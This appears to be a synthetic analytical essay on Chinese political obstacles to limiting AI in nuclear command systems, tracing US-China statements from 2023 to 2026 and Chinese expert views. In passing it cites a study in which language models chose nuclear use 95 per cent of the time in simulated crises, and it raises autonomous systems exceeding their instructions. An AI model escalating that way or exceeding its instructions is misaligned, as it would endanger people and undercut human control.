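# Political obstacles in China to restricting AI in nuclear weapon systems

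## Nuclear command systems, AI and the limits under discussion

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides on a response and sends orders to its nuclear forces. Much of this work is sorting large amounts of data very quickly, and militaries are looking to artificial intelligence (AI) to do more of it. In response, governments and specialists have started to discuss which tasks software should never do. In Lima on 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed on one such limit, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

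Some Chinese arms-control scholars and military researchers would also limit AI in other parts of nuclear command, but China's leadership has accepted nothing beyond that one broad principle. One possible reason is that expert advice does not reach the leaders, or that they reject it. An agreement with Washington may also be too damaging politically. Leaders may fear that American AI will expose China's missiles, and the military may want AI for its own early warning. These explanations could all be true, and they call for different remedies. The evidence for each is mostly indirect, so readers have to distinguish what Chinese officials said or did from what analysts infer.

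### From sensor to launch order

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes the use of a nuclear weapon as the end of a long process, though from outside it looks like a single act by a head of state. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, lists the five functions into which American doctrine divides the work: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing the forces afterwards. One decision is easier to follow through a crisis if the process is instead divided into detection, assessment, options, decision, transmission and targeting.

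States define NC3 differently. According to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), the term in China refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, while the American definition includes the whole infrastructure for awareness, planning, decisions and control of the forces. A promise about "NC3" could therefore cover different equipment in each country.

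The first step is detection, in which infrared satellites pick up the heat of a rocket launch and radars then track the missile. Software could spot a launch, or unusual activity before one, faster than a human operator, which might give leaders more time to respond. It can also report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). The best-known false positive dates from 1983, when the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system reported incoming American missiles and a duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system was wrong.

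Somebody then has to work out whether the warning is real, how large the attack is and where it is heading. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) describes the rule in Russia and the United States that two independent methods of detection must confirm a launch before anyone authorises retaliation. AI could merge data from satellites, radars and intelligence reports into one picture, but if a single model interprets the data from both detection methods, the two confirmations are no longer fully independent. Such a model would also have few past nuclear crises to learn from, and Su and colleagues warn that an adversary could deliberately corrupt its training data.

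Staff officers prepare options for the leader. Software that sorts data, assesses threats or proposes options while a human makes the decision is called decision support, and much of the disagreement is about how far to trust it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, cites a King's College London study of simulated international crises in which large language models, the systems behind chatbots, resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. The commentary dismisses the scenario, arguing that no political leader would surrender the most important decision of a lifetime to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgement. That may well be right, but even leaders with full authority choose from the options put in front of them, and the argument does less to address automation bias, in which people come to mistake a machine's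 suggestions for their own conclusions.

The decision itself happens under severe time pressure. According to AI Frontiers, there are traditionally roughly 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and weigh a response, but manoeuvring hypersonic weapons cut this to under ten minutes because sensors detect them later. The pressure is worst for a state that plans to launch on warning (in Chinese terminology, "early-warning counterstrike"), which means firing its retaliatory missiles after sensors report an attack but before the incoming missiles land. A machine could in theory make the decision as well, and the Lima statement addresses this step.

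Once China's leader has decided to launch, the order would most likely go straight from the top military body to the nuclear launch units, bypassing the joint command that runs conventional campaigns, according to a study for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute cited in Saalman (2026), *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*. AI could monitor the communications network for faults and find a route that still works after damage.

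Targeting takes place partly before the decision, in war plans, and partly after it, in missile guidance. AI can improve navigation and target selection and help a missile respond to defences. Saalman lists China's DF-26 missile and hypersonic glide vehicles among the systems that appear to use AI for these purposes. The same technology could help find the other side's mobile launchers and submarines, which are the core of a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. A state that doubts its ability to retaliate has more reason to launch early or build more weapons. AI can therefore affect what most Western and many Chinese nuclear experts call strategic stability, a balance in which neither side gains by striking first or racing to build. Chinese leaders use the term more loosely, to mean the stability of the whole relationship between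 two countries.

It is uncertain how much AI these systems already contain. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Kristensen and Korda write in 2026 that AI clearly contributes to the development and operation of many NC3 systems, though they report that it is assumed to serve mainly in support roles such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring. The accounts may differ partly over what counts as part of NC3. Software that predicts radar failures, for example, could be included or excluded. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check either account.

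### Four possible limits

There is no treaty on AI in nuclear forces and no standard list of what one might contain. Most of the proposed limits fall under four ideas, which can be roughly ordered by how much they would forbid.

The least demanding is a rule that AI may not decide to launch. The Lima statement expresses it as a principle, and a section of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The rule costs little. AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi agreed to it easily because neither would ever have considered the alternative, and mentions a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, the People's Liberation Army, in which nuclear decision-making did not appear once. (Published tenders are weak evidence here, since a nuclear command project is about the last thing a military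 would advertise.)

The United States and China have no agreed definition of human control, so it is unclear what the rule requires. One government might take it to mean a human in the loop, where the machine waits for a person to approve. Another might accept a human on the loop, where the machine acts unless a person steps in. The rule's scope also depends on its wording. In 2022 France, Britain and the United States promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and the word "informing" extends the promise to sensors and analysts. Shanahan points out that an early draft of an American declaration on military AI used the same language, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. Even the broad wording allows AI software at each critical step, provided a human is involved.

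A promise not to use AI to attack the other side's NC3 would go further. It would restrict a state's offensive operations rather than its own command system, covering attacks such as a cyber intrusion that corrupts warning data or AI-guided conventional missiles aimed at command posts. Such attacks are dangerous because a leader who loses sensors or communications in a crisis cannot tell whether a nuclear strike is about to follow. Su and colleagues recount that during the conflict of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance and target recognition, and one strike hit an air base close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. But the danger came from the missile's speed and target, and a missile with older guidance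 would have raised the same question. A ban confined to AI would still allow the same attack by other means, and neither side could easily verify what the other's cyber units were preparing.

A third rule would keep nuclear warheads off uncrewed platforms such as drone aircraft and robotic submarines. A vehicle that carries a warhead for hours or days, perhaps out of contact, depends on its own software for a long time between release and detonation. The closest example is Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that Russia claimed to have tested in October 2025. The following month Russia launched the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine designed to carry it. Drafters would struggle to define an uncrewed platform, since every ballistic missile is uncrewed too. Russia's Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that Russia says flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, falls somewhere between a missile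 and a drone.

Limits on decision support and early warning would be the most restrictive, because they cover the uses that militaries want. Short of a ban, two governments might agree that software should never be the sole source of an attack warning, or settle on common standards for testing it. Shanahan proposes that American leaders require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind nuclear planning. The US government has shown no sign of giving up these uses. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", with humans keeping the authority. Checking compliance would also be awkward, because each side would have to show the other how its warning software works.

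Set against the six steps, the four limits leave large gaps.

| Step | Possible use of AI | Limit that would restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Spotting launches in sensor data | Limits on early warning |
| Assessment | Merging feeds and judging whether an attack is real | Limits on early warning and decision support |
| Options | Comparing and ranking responses | Limits on decision support |
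| Decision | Ordering a launch | No AI launch decision |
| Transmission | Monitoring and routing a state's own communications | None of the four |
| Targeting | Guidance, retargeting, finding launchers | Only where the target is NC3 or the platform is uncrewed |

A state can fully comply with the first rule and still use AI at the other five steps. Suppose one program flags a launch, another rates the warning as almost certainly real, a third recommends a response, and the leader approves it four minutes later. A human made the decision, but the Lima wording does not settle how much control he had.

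Governments can also adopt confidence-building measures instead of a treaty. These are voluntary steps, such as hotlines or notifications, that reduce the risk of misreading without limiting weapons. In September 2024, for example, China told the United States, France and some other countries in advance that it would test an intercontinental missile. Proposals for both treaties and confidence-building measures often begin in Track II dialogues, in which experts from two countries hold unofficial talks and may pass the results to their governments. Track 1 is official diplomacy, and Track 1.5 mixes officials with outsiders.

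### China's arsenal, doctrine and chain of command

China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States or Russia, but is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate its stockpile at about 620 warheads. The United States has 3,700 and Russia about 4,400. The United States and Russia each deploy about 1,800 of these, on missiles or at bases with operational forces. By the same measure China may deploy 34, an estimate that Kristensen and Korda call very uncertain, and it stores nearly all the rest away from the launchers. The familiar comparison of 620 Chinese warheads with 1,800 each for the United States and Russia therefore understates the gap, because it sets China's whole stockpile against only the deployed warheads of the other two.

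China's nuclear arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and the US Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. Many in Washington see a sprint toward parity, but Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, draws on Chinese sources and finds that the force has grown or paused depending on whom China's leaders saw as the main adversary. Even 1,000 warheads would be only about a quarter of either the current American or Russian stockpile, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The forecast may also be too high, because it appears to extend the growth rate of 2019 to 2023, while the Pentagon's latest report describes slower production. American intelligence has overestimated the arsenal's growth before: a 1984 study projected more than 800 Chinese warheads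 by 1994, but the Pentagon still put the number in the low 200s in 2020.

China's official nuclear doctrine rests on no first use, its pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Its defence policy states that this applies "at any time and under any circumstances" and describes the arsenal as the minimum that national security requires, without specifying how large that is. Because the pledge limits China to retaliation, it makes the country's security depend on warheads that can survive an attack. However, Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have privately reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons struck China's nuclear forces.

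Early-warning counterstrike is another borderline case for China's no-first-use pledge. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards this posture and cites new silos and warning satellites, but Kristensen and colleagues think the same evidence falls short of proving a formal change. The posture is compatible with the pledge on paper, because the enemy would already have fired. But if the warning were false, China's retaliation would be a first strike, so keeping the pledge would depend on the reliability of the sensors and software behind the warning.

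China's national report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty describes nuclear command as highly centralised and says that the Central Military Commission, the body that runs the armed forces, orders any rise in alert. Outside analysts have reconstructed six alert stages. At the fourth, designated base commanders gain authority to launch, but only once they receive a formal order from the Commission, which is the sixth stage. Xi chairs the Commission. AI Frontiers goes further than the official report and says that under China's "Chairman Responsibility System" the chairman alone has the authority to launch. Xi's recent purges of senior officers, including leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, also make it seem unlikely that he would let the military hold warheads in normal times. Because Xi already guards the launch decision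 so closely from his own generals, he gave up nothing by promising to keep it from a machine. His promise is therefore poor evidence of what limits on AI he would accept at the other five stages.

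## What China has refused and what it has agreed to since 2023

China turned down several broader promises about AI and nuclear weapons before it accepted the one sentence that Xi and Biden affirmed in Lima. Xi has since endorsed the general idea of human control over AI at two summits with Donald Trump. An American minister says Xi also made a new promise about military operations, but neither government has put it in writing. The wording matters because a few words can change whether a promise covers one step of nuclear command or nearly all of them.

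### The American sentence

The broader promises mostly come from one sentence in the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy. In that sentence, the US government promised to "maintain a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

In ChinaTalk's podcast interview *Nukes and AI*, two former officials recall how the sentence came about. Chris McGuire suggested in mid-2021, while working at the White House, that the United States renounce AI for nuclear decisions. A national commission on AI had recommended similar restrictions earlier that year. He says Defense Department officials found the idea strange, and that it got into the review almost because they had more pressing concerns. McGuire also complains that people misquote the policy as "no AI in NC3". He thinks AI has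 to be used throughout the command system, where it will improve early warning and detection, and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president.

His reading is narrower than the sentence, which also covers informing the decision. A Chinese official could reasonably have asked how many people the American text would require China to put between its sensors and its leader.

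The other former official, Pranay Vaddi, was senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff. He says the United States worked for a couple of years to get a similar statement from China.

### Two failures in 2023

The United States first put the sentence into a non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which it published in February 2023 and invited other governments to endorse. It removed the sentence from the November 2023 version so that it would not deter countries from endorsing the rest. Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's senior arms-control official, explained at the United Nations that many governments had welcomed the statement but that the subject needed "much more discussion". Lawfare's commentary *Too Much Too Soon* counts China among the states that balked and adds that it is unclear which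 others did. Because other states balked too, the deletion is only partly evidence of China's position.

The second attempt was at the Biden-Xi summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023. A Hong Kong newspaper, citing unnamed sources, had reported beforehand that the two men would pledge to ban AI from the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge and set up no formal talks on the subject. Biden's aides said only that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, would keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's top foreign-policy official.

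Lawfare suggests several reasons why China held back, all inferred from outside. The two governments had barely discussed military AI with each other, so even a non-binding statement was ambitious. The United States had already made the promise on its own, and its deputy defence secretary had repeated it earlier that month, so Beijing would have taken on a new commitment without getting a new one in return. Chinese officials may also have shown "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. For these reasons, they could have turned the idea down even if they thought it sensible.

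If so, presenting the idea differently might be enough to change the answer. Lawfare expected that to take a while because the two governments trusted each other so little.

### Geneva and Seoul, 2024

Biden had also asked Xi for talks on the risks of AI in general, and officials from the two countries held them in Geneva in May 2024. The only public account of what China said there about nuclear weapons comes from the American side. Tarun Chhabra, director of technology at the National Security Council, told a conference that June that China did not accept the American position, according to The Washington Times (2024). The newspaper reported that Beijing had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces during the talks.

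The newspaper quotes Chhabra directly on what the United States wanted, but it paraphrases him on what China refused. He said the American position was that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon". That goes further than a rule about who makes the decision, since software that rates an incoming attack as real is arguably very near the decision to launch. The Washington Times adds that Washington wanted China to keep humans in the loop for actions related to nuclear command and control, which is broader still. China may therefore have refused a promise that covered its warning and planning systems, or it may equally have refused to give Washington any promise about nuclear weapons at all. Chhabra's remarks fit both readings, and the two readings would have different implications for a future negotiator.

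Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, was more hopeful at the same conference. He said that China was reluctant to discuss anything that might imply a limit on its nuclear build-up, but that it might be willing to talk about other nuclear issues, including AI. He and Chhabra do not necessarily contradict each other, because a government can be willing to discuss a subject but unwilling to make commitments on it. Campbell's distinction also makes sense from Beijing's side, because a promise about who decides to launch does not cap the number of warheads.

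The Americans had little to offer in return. Chhabra said the Geneva channel was not a place to negotiate "our technology protection measures", the policies that keep advanced American technology out of China. Nobody has shown that China asked for concessions on them, but Washington had ruled out any such concessions.

In September 2024 South Korea hosted a summit in Seoul on responsible AI in the military domain. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported that about 100 countries attended and 60 adopted a non-binding "blueprint for action". China did not sign the blueprint, which included a pledge to maintain human control and involvement for "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, in wording close to the American sentence.

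China's not adopting the blueprint is weaker evidence of a refusal than Geneva. The blueprint dealt with military AI in general, so a government could object to another part of it or to the whole exercise. About 40 other countries at the summit did not adopt it either. GZERO Media cites experts who said that China had told the United Nations that powerful weapon systems should stay under human control, but had avoided direct official statements about AI and nuclear weapons.

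Chinese officials had acknowledged the danger for three years while declining the American proposal for addressing it. In 2021 Beijing published a position paper on military AI that warned of "strategic miscalculation", the escalation of conflicts and damage to the global strategic balance, according to War on the Rocks (2026), an online journal of defence analysis.

### The Lima statement

Two months after the Seoul summit, Xi accepted a version of the promise when he met Biden in Lima. According to the White House account of the meeting, both presidents endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

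The sentence leaves out most of what the older American text contained. It covers only "the decision", while the American text covers "all actions", and it omits the phrases "informing and executing" and "in the loop". Because it refers only to "maintaining" human control, neither government had to change any procedure to comply.

In a second sentence of the same paragraph, about military AI as a whole, the leaders stressed the need to consider the risks carefully and to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner". That sentence does not prohibit any use, and the account of the meeting names no one responsible for working out what either sentence requires.

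Governments publish their own accounts, or readouts, of such meetings, and these often differ. Much of the American readout of the Lima meeting lists what Biden alone said, including his condemnation of North Korea's deployment of troops to Russia and his concerns about Chinese trade policy and cyberattacks. The nuclear sentence is attributed to both leaders, and according to Vaddi the same sentence appears in China's readout. "I wouldn't call it an agreement," he told ChinaTalk, though he thinks it shows a shared intent and that matching sentences count as a win by the standards of arms-control diplomacy with China. McGuire adds that Chinese officials are rarely willing to say anything on nuclear policy. Both men served in the administration that obtained the statement, so they have some reason to value it, but Vaddi still claims much less for it than the many press reports that called it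 an "agreement".

The sentence is well documented, but the available explanations of why Beijing accepted it are inferences from the timing and the text.

The United States spent two years seeking the promise, and China reportedly rejected it six months before the leaders agreed. That history does not fit well with the claim, in the guest commentary in AI Frontiers, that they agreed easily because neither would have considered letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The commentary may be right that neither leader objected to the basic idea, but something else must have been in the way.

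One possible explanation for China's change is the wording of the Lima text, which Vaddi calls "much simpler" and less expansive than the American one. This might be enough to explain the change if the short version was new to the Chinese side in late 2024, but not if American officials had already proposed it in Geneva. The drafts, which might show whether they had, are not public.

The form had also changed from June, when Chhabra said that all countries should "sign up" to an American policy. In Lima, the two leaders made the statement jointly, in a paragraph that credited each government with co-sponsoring the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations. This joint presentation should reduce reactive devaluation. The statement also let Xi address nuclear risk without reopening the arms-control talks that China had suspended in July. Biden had two months left in office, so his officials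 had little time to demand details.

### The dialogue of 2026

China still did not join the multilateral texts after Lima. In February 2026, it did not sign the declaration from the next summit in the Seoul series, held in A Coruña, Spain. The United States did not sign either, so it is hard to infer much from China's decision.

The two governments discussed AI again when Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that they would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). It was to be the two countries' first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

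Economic officials did the preparation. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September, and the US side proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as part of consultations on trade and the economy. That setting probably made it easier to start talking, but it is less promising for discussing nuclear command, which neither official controls.

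When Xi visited the White House later that month, the two governments issued different readouts, both quoted in War on the Rocks. According to the Chinese readout, the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent its misuse, and AI "must be kept under human control". According to the American one, they agreed to establish a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", hold the next exchange by November 2026 and set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but Chinese accounts have continued to call it AI.

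The Chinese line about human control applies to all AI, but it doesn't specify a weapon, a decision or a person who has to be in control. A government could therefore cite it in support of almost any policy. Although it sounds like an extension of the Lima sentence, it would be harder to break.

War on the Rocks treats the September arrangements as confidence-building measures because they have no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI. The incident channel could still be useful in a crisis like the one the article mentions, in which a false, AI-generated intelligence report nearly "started a war" between the two countries in spring 2026, during American operations against Iran. However, neither of the quoted readouts defines an incident, so it is unclear whether a fault in a missile-warning system would count.

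The United States was also reluctant, and a limited agreement suited both presidents. Trump said in September that he did not want new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Nine days earlier Bessent had set out what he expected of the dialogue. The two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and they would have a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. He did not say whether the channel was working yet, as VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted. (VOA, or Voice of America, is the US government's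 international broadcaster.)

The preparations also showed how differently the two governments treat nuclear subjects in public. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to Wang Yi on 11 November. In the American account, they discussed the importance of talks between leaders on peace and denuclearisation. The Chinese account did not mention denuclearisation.

The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting comes from *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times that relies on the state news agency Xinhua. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report does not connect this to military or nuclear use.

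Xi also spoke of building a "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability". Chinese leaders usually use "strategic stability" in a broad sense, so the phrase may not be the opening for nuclear talks that an arms-control specialist might take it for. A Chinese scholar whom Global Times interviewed used the term in connection with Taiwan, and another linked it to trade.

Bessent described a more specific result the next day. He told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then restated this as an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Both quotations are from *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, another Reuters report, published in The Straits Times.

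If Bessent's account is accurate, this would be the largest step since Lima, because it covers conventional operations as well as nuclear ones, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and he travelled with Trump, so he was well placed to know. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Xi may have repeated his usual line about human control, and Bessent may have given it a military meaning. Or Xi may have said exactly what Bessent reported and preferred not to publish it.

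The wording has problems even if both presidents accept it. A human who is "involved" may have less authority than one who has "control", and a commander who relies on the machine's recommendations is still involved. Bessent's first version refers to decisions that the machine makes, and "major" is undefined. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

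It is unconfirmed whether the exchange due by November took place. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and the White House could count that as the exchange. But their whole meeting lasted about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and it also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan. Press accounts of the visit do not describe a separate session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida, where a joint text could settle what they agreed about military AI.

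### The pattern

| Date | Forum | Proposed limit | China's response | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | US-led declaration | Human involvement in all actions critical to nuclear decisions | Balked, as did others | Commentary in Lawfare; Jenkins did not name China |
| November 2023 | Woodside summit | AI in nuclear command and control | No pledge and no formal talks | American aides and press reports |
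| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Autonomous systems near a launch decision | Rejected | One American official |
| September 2024 | Seoul summit | Human involvement in all actions concerning nuclear use | Did not sign | Public outcome |
| November 2024 | Lima summit | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Accepted | Both governments' readouts |
| September 2026 | Washington summit | AI in general under human control | Endorsed | Chinese readout |
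| November 2026 | Shenzhen summit | No major military operation without a human involved | Accepted, according to Bessent | One American official |

China has accepted short principles at meetings between leaders and declined longer texts that American officials drafted or inspired. Beijing may object to limits on early warning and decision support, which only the longer texts touched, but the forum changed along with the wording, so the refusals cannot be attributed to the wording alone. Nobody is known to have offered Xi the broad American sentence as a joint statement in Lima, or to have put the narrow one to a vote in Seoul. In Geneva, a private, bilateral setting was not enough by itself to produce agreement, but the officials there were far junior to Xi, and the text they discussed is unknown.

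None of the promises China has accepted requires it to remove software, admit inspectors, describe its command system or hold back a weapon. China also did not need a reward to accept them. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. Beijing objected, but Xi still endorsed human control over AI. Disputes over technology evidently do not prevent him from agreeing to a principle that requires no concessions. It is untested whether they would prevent him from agreeing to one that requires major concessions, because Washington is not known to have offered China anything in exchange for a stricter limit.

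Beijing rejected a limit in the spring of 2024 and accepted one in the autumn. China's missiles did not become much safer from American sensors between May and November, and its military had no obvious reason to lose interest in AI for early warning. Those two concerns may explain why the Lima sentence is so narrow, but they cannot easily explain the change of position. The wording, the politics of dealing with Washington or a change in the advice reaching Xi could each explain it.

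## The Chinese experts who favour limits

Chinese scholars, think-tank researchers, military researchers and officials who study arms control and advise on it have published warnings about AI and nuclear weapons since at least 2019. Almost everyone who takes a position accepts the rule that Xi and Biden affirmed in Lima, but few ask in public for a stricter one, and hardly anyone proposes to keep AI out of early warning or decision support. Experts who worry about a risk don't necessarily support a limit. For example, an engineer who finds a flaw in a warning system may only want the money to fix it.

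### Who they are

Zhang Gaosheng works closest to China's diplomats, as a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank. In April 2025 he wrote in The Paper, a state-owned news site in Shanghai, that AI in NC3 could make nuclear escalation more likely in several ways. Alex Richter, summarising the article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, says Zhang sees a growing danger of miscalculation, technical weaknesses and unintended escalation as AI spreads through nuclear infrastructure. Richter does not mention a proposed ban, so it is unclear how much Zhang would prohibit.

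The most detailed proposals come from Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. Fudan is a state university, but it answers to the education ministry rather than to the diplomats or the army. Jiang belongs to the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, has joined several Track II dialogues on US-China strategic stability and has held visiting posts at Harvard and Yale. His fullest list of recommendations is a brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a Seoul-based group of political, military and diplomatic figures: *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang, 2025). (It has a 2025 copyright date, but the network released it in May 2026.)

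Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), in Beijing, is somewhat closer to the government. The think tank, founded in 2018, does commissioned research for ministries, including the foreign ministry. Its deputy director, Xiao Qian, and two of its fellows, Sun Chenghao and Dong Ting, wrote for its June 2026 collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Qi Haotian, a security scholar at Peking University, wrote the chapter on military AI.

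Military researchers presumably know the most about the weapons. Analysts at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wrote in 2021 about AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear forces. In July of that year, Xu Lin and two co-authors wrote in the PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, that AI was a "key variable" for global strategic stability. Jingdong Yuan, a specialist on Chinese security policy, cites their article in a second brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026).

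### From bad data to a wrong decision

The experts describe five dangers, and the first, bad data, can cause most of the others. One Chinese observer cited by the Jamestown Foundation also worries that models have too little nuclear data to learn from. An adversary could make this worse by "data poisoning". The PLA Daily described a version in 2021 in which the adversary works out how a model weighs different kinds of information, then displays some and hides the rest so that the model draws the wrong conclusion. A country could do this without breaking into a computer, for example by driving its missile trucks in a pattern that the other side's software associates with an imminent launch. Other Chinese writers worry about deepfakes, such as a fabricated recording of a general that reaches a foreign intelligence agency.

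A mistake of this kind can grow as it moves up the chain of command. Qi argues that AI at the strategic level involves more than "controlling the button", because militaries embed it at many points where people and machines work together. Several offices may therefore appear to agree on a false warning by the time it reaches the leader, when they have all relied on the same error. Yuan lists three factors that could influence nuclear use: the degree of human control, the effect of AI on the balance between offence and defence, and the possibility that an AI system becomes a single point of failure.

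Excessive trust makes the error harder to catch. Qi warns about leaders who rely too much on advice from AI, or from organisations and people whom AI supports. The second kind of reliance is harder to write a rule for, because a leader who never uses the software may still get its output from a trusted general, who got it from his staff. A requirement to keep a human in the loop would not prevent this, since everyone involved is already human.

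Chinese experts disagree about whether AI would give leaders more or less time to decide. Yuan describes analysts who fear that it will shorten decision times. The Jamestown Foundation cites others who expect software to screen incoming data and separate real warnings from false ones, which would give leaders more time. Both could be right. Faster analysis leaves more time to check a warning, but a commander may act sooner instead, especially if he thinks the other side's machines are just as fast.

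Jiang reports that some Chinese experts believe a no-first-use policy makes NC3 simpler and relieves the time pressure, because a country that expects to absorb an attack before it retaliates does not need to decide within minutes. This argument depends on the country having a reliable second-strike capability, as Jiang acknowledges. It would also lose much of its force if China adopted early-warning counterstrike, which would bring back the short deadline.

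The National University of Defense Technology analysts stress the danger of cyberattacks on nuclear command. They argue that an AI-enabled attack could paralyse nuclear weapon systems too quickly for the victim to detect it, issue warnings and identify the attacker in time. If a leader lost contact with several missile bases during a crisis, the cause could be the rival's military, a third country, a terrorist group or a fault. The leader might lose the ability to retaliate by waiting, or attack a country that did nothing by firing. The analysts think a country that launches on warning would face the most pressure to use nuclear weapons. Xiao adds that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack.

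The experts say less about responsibility. Within a country, when an officer follows a recommendation that nobody can explain and it proves wrong, it is unclear who should answer for it. Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, said in March 2026 that giving algorithms power over life and death erodes accountability in war, according to Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* ("Military uses of AI must stay under human leadership and not run out of control"). In a dispute between governments, one may deny responsibility for a program that exceeded its instructions. Sun lists accountability among the subjects for US-China talks, but in a passage on the ethics of AI in general. None of these writers proposes a rule for assigning blame after a nuclear incident.

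### The Brookings paper of September 2026

Jiang addressed some of these dangers in a paper he wrote with Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Brookings published the paper, *Advancing human control of military AI*, in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to the White House. It presents an American and a Chinese perspective. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, attributes most of the paper's proposals to one author or the other, so not all of them are joint positions.

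Jiang proposed two red lines, that AI should never independently decide to use nuclear weapons and never autonomously attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. She worried that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack might be unable to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

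The first red line repeats the Lima statement, and the second goes further. But both authors would restrict only attacks that a machine starts, so a general could still order an AI-enabled attack on the other side's nuclear command without crossing the second line. The victim could not easily check whether a person had given the order. The rule might make accidents less likely, but it would not solve the attribution problem that the Chinese military analysts described.

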